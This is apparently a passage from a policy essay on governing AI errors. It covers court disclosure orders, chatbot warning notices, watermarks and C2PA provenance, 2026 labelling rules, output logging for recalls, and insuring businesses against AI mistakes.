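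Some lawyers had not heard of the rule, and others could not tell whether it covered them. An American public defender interviewed by Cheong and colleagues called such orders "vague and unenforceable", since nobody agrees on whether a spelling corrector counts as AI. Lawyers also had little to fear. The Federal Court ordered the first lawyer it personally penalised for not declaring AI use to pay $100. He had cited two fake cases, and the court caught him because of those citations, so a lawyer whose AI-drafted filing contained no obvious error ran almost no risk by not declaring it.

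The declarations that courts do receive probably come from the most careful lawyers, because a lawyer who reads practice directions is also likely to read the cases. An opponent who mainly checks declared filings would then be checking the wrong ones. If judges react to labels as the people in the experiments did, they may even trust undeclared filings more than they should.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, would largely avoid requiring declarations of AI use for legal argument in a party's formal statement of its case. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Council's interim report, proposes that such a document need only name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. The Council argues that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it will soon be hard to say when a lawyer has used it, and that declarations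 could raise questions that take up the court's time. It would reserve declarations for AI that generates evidence. This distinction is sound because anyone can look up a citation, however the lawyer produced it, but a judge who reads a witness statement has no other way of knowing that the words are not the witness's own. The final report is expected later in 2026, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*.

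Nobody appears to have measured whether disclosure orders reduce invented citations. Ryan Walter argues in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) that the orders do not work, because a lawyer who ignores the duty to verify under Rule 11 will also ignore a second certificate. He proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite and that the court's software reject any filing that lacks one. His argument about incentives is persuasive, but his evidence is that invented citations are turning up in more cases nationwide, and the number might have grown faster without the orders. In *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Oliver Roberts lists the effect of the orders among the questions that courts cannot answer until Congress requires them to report AI-related sanctions.

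Sanctions data alone would not show whether disclosure orders reduce invented citations, because a judge who asks about AI may also look harder for fakes. Many American federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges in a courthouse have disclosure orders while others do not, so researchers could run a better test by drawing filings from both groups and looking up every citation. If one filing in 200 contains an invented case and the orders halve that rate, they would need about 9,400 filings from each group to detect the difference reliably. Citation-checking software could do the first pass.

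### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) would expect results like the Federal Court's. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that mandated disclosure fails so regularly, in consumer credit, medical consent, privacy and elsewhere, that lawmakers should stop using it. A mandate works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, firms present them honestly, and readers notice, understand and use them. These steps are all difficult, and even if each of the three succeeded half the time, the mandate would work for only one reader in eight.

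Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that clearer wording fixes only one of the problems with mandatory notices. A full explanation is too long to read, a short one leaves out what matters, and each notice competes with all the others a person meets that day. Most people would also rather get advice from someone who has studied the data than study it themselves before every choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that mandates persist because they seem inexpensive and offend nobody, which lets lawmakers appear to have dealt with a problem that needed a stronger rule. A legislature that responded to AI errors only by requiring a banner would be an example.

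The main reply is that disclosure can work even if ordinary people don't read it. American water suppliers have had to report their violations of safety standards to customers since the late 1990s, and the larger ones must mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, found that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30% to 44% at the Massachusetts suppliers it covered. Few households had probably studied the chemistry, and none could switch suppliers. Managers may have feared the reaction of the local newspaper or town council, or disliked putting their failures in writing.

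Disclosure can also change companies' behavior through investors. When the United States first published factories' toxic emissions in 1989, the share prices of some heavy polluters dropped. Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the companies whose share prices dropped most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

The figures in both replies were compulsory, comparable between firms and easy for an outsider to collect. New York's hiring audits fall short on all three. Employers decide for themselves whether they must post an audit, auditors leave out small groups, and there is no public register, so a journalist has to search each website as the students did. A register would cost the city little. The equivalent for chatbots would be to require each firm to send a regulator its error and refusal rates on a common set of questions, along with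 any reports of serious errors. The regulator would publish the rates in one table. Business customers could use it to choose between firms, and the firm with the worst rates would be under pressure to explain them.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument still holds for most consumer notices. It is weaker when a notice reaches people as they are making a decision and tells them one thing to do.

### Two notices for one chatbot

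The example firm could put this notice under its chat window:

> This assistant uses artificial intelligence. Responses may be inaccurate. Please verify important information.

The notice doesn't tell the customer which answers are doubtful or how to check them. Verifying an answer costs her $25 worth of time and saves her at most $8, so she is right to ignore the notice. It may still help the firm, as ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

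Now suppose that the firm has sorted its errors by topic and found that pressure settings make up a tenth of all answers but half of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 settings a month, 100 are wrong, compared with 100 of the other 9,000 answers. It could show the following notice only next to a pressure setting:

> Check this number before you touch the valve. In October we tested 200 pressure settings from this assistant, and 20 were wrong. The maximum for your heater is on the metal plate beside the valve and on page 14 of the manual (open it here). If a wrong answer from us costs you money, call Ana Ruiz on the number below and we will refund up to $400.

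A check is now worth up to $40 to the customer, so checking would be worthwhile even if it cost $25. The notice lowers the cost, perhaps to $2, because it tells her where to find the right number. She also knows whom to call if she uses the wrong setting anyway.

A manager who has to approve the words "20 were wrong" is also likely to notice that checking the chatbot's answers would save customers more than it costs. An employee could check those 1,000 answers for $3,000 a month and, at the usual catch rate, save customers $32,000. With the check in place, about 4 in 200 settings would be wrong, and the firm should test again and update the published number. A firm that would rather not publish the number can stop the chatbot from giving pressure settings, which is also a good result.

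Whether customers would act on the better notice is untested, and the results of Ibrahim and colleagues give reason to doubt it. The firm can find out within a month by showing each notice to half of the 1,000 customers who ask for a setting and counting how many in each half open the manual. A regulator could ask for that trial before making any wording compulsory.

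## Requiring a record of where an output came from

The more specific of the example firm's two notices refers the customer to page 14 of the manual, where she can check the chatbot's number against the manufacturer's. Provenance records extend this idea to every output and can take three forms. An AI mark is a label or hidden signal showing that a machine made the content. A signed history lists who made a file and how they edited it, with a digital signature that reveals later changes. A source trail connects each statement to the documents and the model version behind it.

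| Record | What it can prove about the pressure setting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI mark | A model wrote the answer | Where the number came from |
| Signed history | The firm issued this file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the number was right when the firm signed |
| Source trail | The number came from page 14 of the March edition of the manual | Whether page 14 is right, and whether the model read it correctly |

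Legislators have mostly required AI marks, but a source trail does more to limit the harm from errors.

### How a watermark works

A watermark hides a sign that content is AI-generated in the content itself, for example in tiny changes to an image's pixels. In a common method for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

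About 50% of the tokens in unwatermarked text are ones that watermarking makes more likely. If the share in watermarked text is 60%, a 200-token passage has about 120 of these tokens. Unwatermarked text of the same length reaches that count by chance only about 0.3% of the time. A 50-token watermarked passage has about 30, which unwatermarked text reaches about 10% of the time. A one-line answer is therefore too short to watermark reliably. Rewording a longer answer can also remove the watermark.

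### C2PA, step by step

The best-known signed history is the Content Credential, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Suppose the example firm uses an AI tool to draw a diagram of the heater's valve.

1. The drawing software writes statements about the file, called assertions, such as which tool made it and when.
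2. It runs the image through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The software hashes each assertion too, and collects the hashes in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from an outside company links that key to the signer's name.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds it in the image file. The image hash skips the bytes that hold the manifest, because adding them would otherwise change the result.
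5. A reader's software, called a validator, hashes the image again, compares the results, and checks the signature and the certificate.

If an employee later crops the diagram, the editing software can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so how far a reader can trust a valid credential depends on the signer's reputation.

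Uploading the diagram to a social network usually strips this history, because the platform compresses the image into a new file and drops the manifest. Copying the old manifest to the new file would not help, because the pixels have changed and the hash no longer matches. The platform could check the original and sign a new manifest, or a watermark could carry an identifier that leads back to a stored copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a manifest is evidence when it is present, but that nothing can be concluded from a missing one. A firm can use a manifest to show that a diagram is its own, but a forger can take a screenshot, which leaves the manifest behind.

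*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses even in files that keep their manifests. A photographer had shown how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. The researchers also replaced the timestamp on one image and the location on another without detection. An image from an Arizona government trial passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

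The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. That is reasonable while validators don't have to check for revoked certificates. Most of these faults have technical fixes, which the researchers describe, and C2PA has adopted a few. Stripping of the record is harder to prevent because prevention depends on platforms that gain little from keeping it.

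### Origin is not truth

Even a perfect record shows only where a statement came from, not whether it is true. C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper that credentials do not indicate whether provenance data is true. For example, a signed photograph of a flood can carry a caption naming the wrong town.

The public database of court matters involving AI hallucinations lists 2,203 matters. In 933 of them, according to Demir, a filing cited a real authority for something the authority does not support. A watermark on those filings would have shown that a model wrote them, a signature would have shown who filed them, and a certified copy of each cited decision would have proved that the decision exists, but none of these would have corrected the citation.

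A source trail makes a citation easier to check, though it can't prove that the citation is right either. If the trail leads to one paragraph, the reader doesn't have to search a 40-page decision. The trail should show the surrounding text too. In the earlier example of the veteran's appeal, the correct deadline was in the paragraph after the cited one. The trail also has to record what the system used to produce the answer. Some systems write an answer first and look for a supporting source afterwards, which produces a convincing link to a document that didn't influence the answer.

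### Aircraft parts and prescription drugs

An aircraft part normally comes with a release certificate, on which an approved manufacturer or repair shop confirms that the part meets its design and is fit to install. In Europe, a maintenance firm may not install most parts without one. In 2023, maintenance staff at TAP Air Portugal doubted the paperwork for an engine part and asked the manufacturer, Safran, which found that the certificate was forged. The seller, AOG Technics of London, had been supplying parts with false certificates for years. Airlines and repair shops then searched their purchase records and traced suspect parts to more than 100 engines.

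The purchase records made it possible to find the parts that the certificates had failed to keep out. The forgeries had worked because buyers accepted the certificates without confirming them with the company named on them. A digital signature automates that confirmation, provided somebody checks for revoked keys. Nobody knows how many accidents the certificates prevent, because there is no comparable airline industry without them.

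The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 created a similar system for prescription drugs. Manufacturers print a serial number on each package. Wholesalers and pharmacies must trade only with authorised partners, keep records of each purchase, and set aside and investigate suspicious packages. Congress set November 2023 as the deadline for tracing individual packages electronically, but the FDA postponed enforcement in stages and gave small pharmacies until at least November 2026. It is too early to tell whether package-level tracing has reduced counterfeits.

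Earlier, less detailed records had mixed results. In a 2020 review, the US health department's inspector general could trace most of the drugs it selected from owner to owner, but not always from place to place. Gilead, which makes HIV medicines, said in 2022 that distributors had sold more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles with forged sales histories over two years. Some were genuine Gilead bottles with other pills inside, which a serial number would not have exposed because it identifies only the bottle.

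Both systems depend on buyers who must refuse goods without a record and can ask the supposed issuer whether a record is real. This works because honest sellers want the certificate. AI marks create the opposite incentive, because someone passing off a fake photograph as real benefits from removing the mark. Requiring people to refuse unmarked content would make no sense, since most of it is human work. A refusal rule could work for the other two records. A newspaper could decline news photographs without a signed history, and a court could reject a citation that comes without a copy of the source. The example firm could stop its chatbot from using any document that lacks an edition and a date to answer questions.

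### The rules in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their systems' audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to give systems already on the market until 2 December, so the duty now covers both. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Article 50(4) also requires organisations that use AI to visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

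Companies can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission reports that it had 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code requires signed metadata (information stored in the file) and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only system that meets the metadata requirement. If IPTC is right, the code relies on the system whose weaknesses Golaszewski and colleagues documented.

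Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the code requires only a watermark for plain text in a chat window, because such text can't hold metadata, and requires no mark for text under 200 tokens. The chatbot's answer about the water heater would probably carry no mark. Reed Smith reads the Commission's guidelines as exempting AI translations from marking, but Orrick lists them as not exempt. By 2 February 2027, the code's signatories must provide a way to find the right detection tool without trying every company's.

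China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the metadata of files. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If the only evidence is the uploader's declaration, they say the content may be AI-generated, and if they only detect traces of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content. These three levels are sensible because they keep platforms from presenting weak evidence as proof.

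California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures in audiovisual content and offer visible ones, as *Unspectacular Feed* notes. The hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date from January to August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly removing it.

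### How often platforms keep the marks

That ban addresses the weakest point in the system. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms in September. Free checking tools could detect AI signals in 15 of the 17 files. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. TikTok did not label either file from OpenAI's tools, and X did not label an image from Meta's.

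When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can read generally survived. This supports the EU code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata, and the use of watermarks that several companies share. Google has been working with OpenAI, Apple and others on its SynthID watermark, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

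Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts, most of them on subjects such as war, floods and politics. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the researchers identified as deepfakes in these risky contexts. The typical deepfake had 160,000 views. It is hard to be sure by eye whether a video is a deepfake, and the upload test used one prompt, so the figures for single platforms are rough. Platforms seem to be improving. In an earlier test that the study cites, Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads, though that test used a different set of tools.

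The EU's marking deadline in December will not fix this, because nearly all the test files already carried signals in September. According to Reed Smith, the Commission's guidelines do not treat a platform that only hosts other people's content as a deployer. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but does not require labels.

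More aggressive labelling would also mislabel some human-made work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels on their own work. Auditors should therefore upload human-made files too and count the false labels.

### What to log

The example firm would need a log to find the other customers who received the same wrong pressure setting, because none of these marks would help it do so. The EU code treats logging of outputs as an optional supplement. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and firms must keep them for at least six months. After the 2026 amendments, those duties begin in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A parts seller's chatbot would ordinarily fall outside both groups, so the firm has to decide for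 itself what to keep.

| What to log | What it lets the firm find after an error |
|---|---|
| The question, the full answer and the time | Everyone who received the same wrong statement |
| The exact model version, instructions and settings | Every answer since a faulty update |
| Each document used, with its edition and passage | Every answer that relied on an outdated page |
| Any action the system took in other software | Orders, refunds or deadlines to reverse |
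| Who reviewed or edited the answer | Errors that an employee introduced or missed |
| A way to reach the customer, stored separately | Where to send the correction |

The firm should save the answer instead of planning to recreate it later, because a model can answer the same question differently the next time and developers retire old versions.

### A recall

Suppose the manufacturer lowers the maximum pressure for one heater on 1 September and issues a new page 14. The firm adds the new manual to its system but forgets to remove the old one. On 30 November a customer reports a broken heater.

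The log entry for her answer lists the old page 14 as the source. The firm searches the 30,000 answers it has sent since 1 September and finds 240 that used that page. It pays an employee $720 to read them, and she finds that 180 gave the outdated maximum. Sending 180 corrections at $2 each costs $360. If half of those customers have not yet touched the valve and those 90 all act on the message, they avoid $36,000 in damage. The firm then removes the old manual and searches for other outdated documents.

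If the firm had saved only the text of its answers, it could have searched them for the wrong pressure. But that pressure is right for other heaters, so the search might have returned 900 answers, which would have cost $2,700 to read. Without any log of its answers, the firm would have had to send 30,000 warnings at a cost of $60,000, more than the recall would have saved. Most recipients would have had no problem to fix, and they might have ignored the next warning.

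A faulty model update is harder to trace, because it may spoil only some answers. The firm can use the log to narrow the search to answers from that version, then check a sample from each topic to find where the errors are concentrated. If the developer records which customers run which version, it can warn all 50 firms at once, which no single firm can do.

Storage is cheap, since even at 50 kilobytes an answer the firm's log grows by only half a gigabyte a month. Privacy is the larger concern. Customers put personal details in their questions, so the firm has reason to limit access and delete what it no longer needs. But deleting everything after six months would be too soon for a heater that fails after a year. The firm could delete the wording of old questions and keep the answers, sources, model versions and a protected contact address for longer.

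A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it. Hashing offers a cheap protection. Each entry's hash can include the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash of entry i. Changing or deleting one entry alters every later hash. If the firm sends the latest hash to an outside auditor each day, the auditor can detect changes to earlier entries. The method doesn't reveal answers the firm never logged, so the auditor should also pose as a customer, ask some questions, and check that the exchanges appear in the log.

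A regulator or insurer can test a firm's record-keeping with a drill. It picks one sentence from an old answer and asks the firm to list every other answer that relied on the same source. A firm isn't ready for a real recall if it needs weeks to produce the list, or if the list misses answers the regulator or insurer collected as a customer.

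## Insuring against AI errors

An insurer that pays for a firm's AI errors has its own interest in good records, because fewer errors mean fewer claims. Insurance can therefore reduce errors as well as spread their cost. But it also creates moral hazard, because a firm that no longer bears its losses has less reason to prevent them.

Suppose the law makes the example firm pay $400 for each of its 200 wrong answers a month, and every affected customer claims. Without insurance, the firm would spend $30,000 on checking to save $64,000 in payouts. If an insurer agrees to cover every claim for a flat premium of $85,000 a month, checking no longer saves the firm any money, so the firm stops checking.

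### How an insurer can reduce errors

The insurer can restore the incentive through its prices. It expects claims of $80,000 a month from a firm that doesn't check its answers and $16,000 from one that does. It could add $5,000 for its own costs and charge $85,000 and $21,000. The firm would then save $64,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on checking. The insurer could also make checking a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the firm stops. Both methods require the insurer to find out whether the firm checks, for example by reading the logs or planting wrong answers for the employee to catch.

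A deductible, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself, works without inspection. Checking prevents 160 errors a month, so with a $200 deductible it saves the firm $32,000 a month, slightly more than the checking costs. With a $100 deductible it saves only $16,000, so the firm won't check.

Insurers can also learn from claims. If the same wrong setting ruins one heater a year at each of the 50 firms that use the model, each firm may blame bad luck. An insurer that covers all 50 sees 50 similar claims and can warn all the firms.

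All this works only if the insurer would have to pay for the errors. If only one victim in ten claims, checking saves the insurer $6,400 a month, so it cannot offer a discount that covers the $30,000 cost. Where the law provides no compensation for a loss, as with purely financial losses under the EU's Product Liability Directive, liability insurers have no reason to prevent it. But a firm can also insure against losses that don't come from lawsuits, such as damage to its own property, lost income or refunds it has promised customers.

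Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for regulation by insurance in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they compared insurers to regulators, because insurers set standards of conduct and monitor behaviour, and to courts, because insurers verify harm and decide who caused it. Insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. The history of insurance offers some support for their view and some strong evidence against it.

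### Boilers and anaesthetics

Steam boilers suited this kind of insurance unusually well. An explosion could level a factory, and much of the loss fell on the owner, so owners wanted cover regardless of how courts assigned liability. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, insured boilers and regularly sent inspectors to check them for corrosion and faulty safety valves. Owners who ignored the inspectors could lose their cover.

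Explosions became rarer over the following decades, but manufacturers also made better boilers and states adopted safety codes, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed. Trout and colleagues also credit insurers' engineers with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but by then states had made employers responsible for injuries and required them to insure, so the engineers' contribution is hard to isolate too. Boilers were also easier to inspect than AI is, because a sound boiler usually stayed sound for months, while a developer can replace a model overnight.

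Anaesthetists have used malpractice claims to learn how to prevent injuries. American malpractice insurers raised their premiums steeply in the 1970s, and in the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors study insurers' confidential files on finished cases. In many of the worst cases, the patient had stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody had noticed in time. A finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood and a sensor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath could reveal this. Anaesthetists drew on malpractice claims to write monitoring standards, which eventually required both instruments.

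Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage accounted for 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% in the 1990s. Premiums fell too, even though the average payment per successful claim rose.

Drugs, equipment and training improved over the same years, and there was no comparison group of anaesthetists without the standards, so the project cannot be credited with the whole tenfold fall. Still, most studies of malpractice law find that the threat of a lawsuit does little for patients. In anaesthesia, claims also supplied information, which the profession turned into a specific instruction that doctors could follow with a fairly cheap instrument. Similarly, if an AI insurer found that half of all claims concerned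 pressure settings, it could require a person to check those settings.

### Why cyber insurers did less

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for AI insurance and the least encouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurance did little to reduce its customers' risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often failed to capture how well a company had set up its safeguards. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security rarely paid less for cover. Brokers and customers resisted closer inspection, and insurers that insisted on it could lose business to less demanding competitors.

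Cyber insurers also learned less from claims than the anaesthetists did. The lawyers they supply to oversee investigations sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because the other side could use it in court. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment) in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums when it came.

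Insurers have since improved. Trout and colleagues note that insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and use automated scans that can assess an applicant's security from outside in minutes. Ordinary AI errors may also be easier to predict than hacking, because no attacker is adapting to the safeguards. But a questionnaire would work no better for AI. If insurers asked whether a person reviews the chatbot's answers, a firm whose reviewer catches 80% of errors and a firm whose reviewer approves everything could both truthfully say yes.

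Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz had already replied to Ben-Shahar and Logue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Critics document insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to cooperate on safety, or helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. The last of these is a serious problem for AI because an insurer profits when claims fall, even if errors don't. If the example firm made its complaints form harder to find and the share of victims who claim fell from 10% to 5%, the insurer would save $4,000 a month and the firm's customers would be worse off.

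*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reconciles the two sides by considering what would happen without insurance. Insurance can reduce harm most where firms would otherwise take too little care, because they couldn't pay for a disaster or are overconfident about avoiding one. It can do less about small product accidents, because customers and courts already punish firms for those. This division is sensible, but it assumes that customers can recognise a bad product. They often can't recognise a bad AI answer, so insurance may do more to reduce everyday errors than the article suggests, provided that somebody measures those errors.

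A firm can find out whether its insurer rewards care by asking for two quotes, one that assumes it checks its AI outputs and one that assumes it doesn't. If the difference in premiums is smaller than the cost of checking, the insurance only spreads the loss. A regulator can test whether insurance reduces errors by comparing error rates in random samples of AI answers from before and after firms buy cover, which is a better test than counting claims.

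### AI exclusions and AI policies in 2026

Most business insurance policies were written without AI in mind, so they may cover losses that the insurer never priced. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

Insurers have started to remove coverage for AI errors. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The table follows Insurance Journal's descriptions of these exclusions.

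| Form | Policy it changes | Losses from generative AI that it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation | The chatbot's wrong setting scalds a customer |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | The chatbot falsely accuses a rival of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage | AI-written instructions sold with a valve lead a customer to break her heater |

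General liability policies don't usually cover financial losses without injury or damage. If a customer paid for a repair visit she didn't need, the firm would have to rely on professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in advice and services. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for such policies and for those that protect directors. According to CSIS, it applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A firm could lose its cover because the opposing lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the loss.

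CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April 2026. Insurers with approval may not use the exclusions. AIG, for instance, obtained permission but said it had no plans to use them. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the three standard forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Adoption will become clearer as policies come up for renewal.

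Many firms may not notice the change. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 business insurance buyers in six countries in early 2025. More than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI. Over two-thirds of all respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for such cover, though the association warns that this figure is surprisingly high. Firms that had suffered severe AI failures were keener on insurance than others. This is a sign of adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most likely to buy.

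Several insurers now sell cover that explicitly includes AI risks. Armilla offers up to $25 million for losses from hallucinations and other poor performance. AIUC offers up to $50 million but requires customers to meet its own AIUC-1 standard. Either limit would be ample for the example firm, whose worst month would cost $4 million. A harder problem for such a firm is that some policies exclude companies that use someone else's model. For example, an addition to AXA XL's cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of services such as ChatGPT.

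The largest developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, while the claims against it run into billions. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Developers also cap what they owe their business customers, so much of the risk stays with those customers, some of whom are losing their own cover.

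CSIS sees this as a retreat that could slow the use of AI. According to the same paper, Abraham and Sharkey argued in May 2026 that such worries are overblown. Insurers already pay some AI claims under ordinary policies, and the two scholars expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. The new policies support their view, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it became a large business without making its customers much safer.

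### The nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies them to generative AI and identifies three as the most serious problems: maximum possible loss, average loss and unequal information.

| Test | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
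|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell chance errors from built-in ones |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | One failure could disrupt many businesses at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and large-scale misinformation can make losses unusually high |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses occur to estimate a rate | There are few past claims, and uses differ widely |
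| Unequal information | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to verify safeguards, and risky firms are keenest to buy |
| Premiums | Prices cover the losses and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Coverage limits | Limits are high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | Insurance might pay for harmful or biased content |
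| Legality | The law allows the cover and is clear enough to price | Rules on copyright and liability are still changing |

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and they cover a very broad category. The example firm's chatbot would rate much better than generative AI as a whole. The firm can measure its error rate from a sample, it knows that a wrong answer costs $400 on average, and it can let the insurer plant errors to test the firm's checker. This addresses two of the three worst problems, which suggests that insurers should assess each use separately instead of excluding all generative AI. The third problem, the maximum possible loss, remains because the firm can do nothing about the other companies that depend on the same model.

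### When one model fails everywhere

According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. To see why, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay 1,000 × 1% × $1 million = $10 million a year.

If the firms' losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total typically strays from $10 million, is

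$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million

With $20 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. Now suppose all the firms use one model, and they lose money only when it fails. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but the standard deviation is

$1,000 million × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99.5 million

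The insurer needs $1 billion to survive the bad year. If investors want 5% a year for keeping that money available, the insurer's costs rise by $50 million a year, compared with $1 million in the independent case. Each firm would pay roughly $60,000 a year instead of $11,000 to insure the same expected loss of $10,000.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, but even a correlation of 0.01 between any two firms' losses raises the standard deviation from $3.1 million to about $10.4 million. Adding customers does not help much when losses are correlated. A tenfold increase in customers cuts the standard deviation from 31% of expected losses to 10% if losses are independent, but leaves it at about ten times expected losses if all customers depend on one model.

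Insurers can reduce the problem by limiting how many of their customers rely on each model. If the 1,000 firms were split evenly between four models that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall to about $50 million. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply more than 80% of the models businesses use, which makes such a split difficult. Different models can also share a weakness. Most application developers keep a second provider in reserve, which protects them if a model goes offline but not if it gives wrong answers that go unnoticed.

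For now, Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its hallucinations. This protects the insurer but could exclude the loss the example firm wants to insure against. It also leads to disputes over what caused a loss. Without a log of the model version and the documents used for an answer, nobody may be able to tell whether the model invented a pressure setting or copied it from an outdated manual.

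The policy should also define what counts as one event. Suppose a faulty update produces 10,000 wrong answers that cost customers $400 each, and the firm's deductible is $1,000 per event. If the update is one event, the insurer pays $3,999,000, but if each answer is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing because each loss is below the deductible. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two.

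### Making cover compulsory

Legislators could require AI firms to carry liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. The best reason is that some firms could never pay for the harm they might cause. The example firm, with $500,000 in assets, had no reason to spend $20,000 on testing an update that could cost its customers $4 million. If it had to insure against the full loss, an insurer that could verify the test would reduce the premium by about $40,000, and the firm would run the test.

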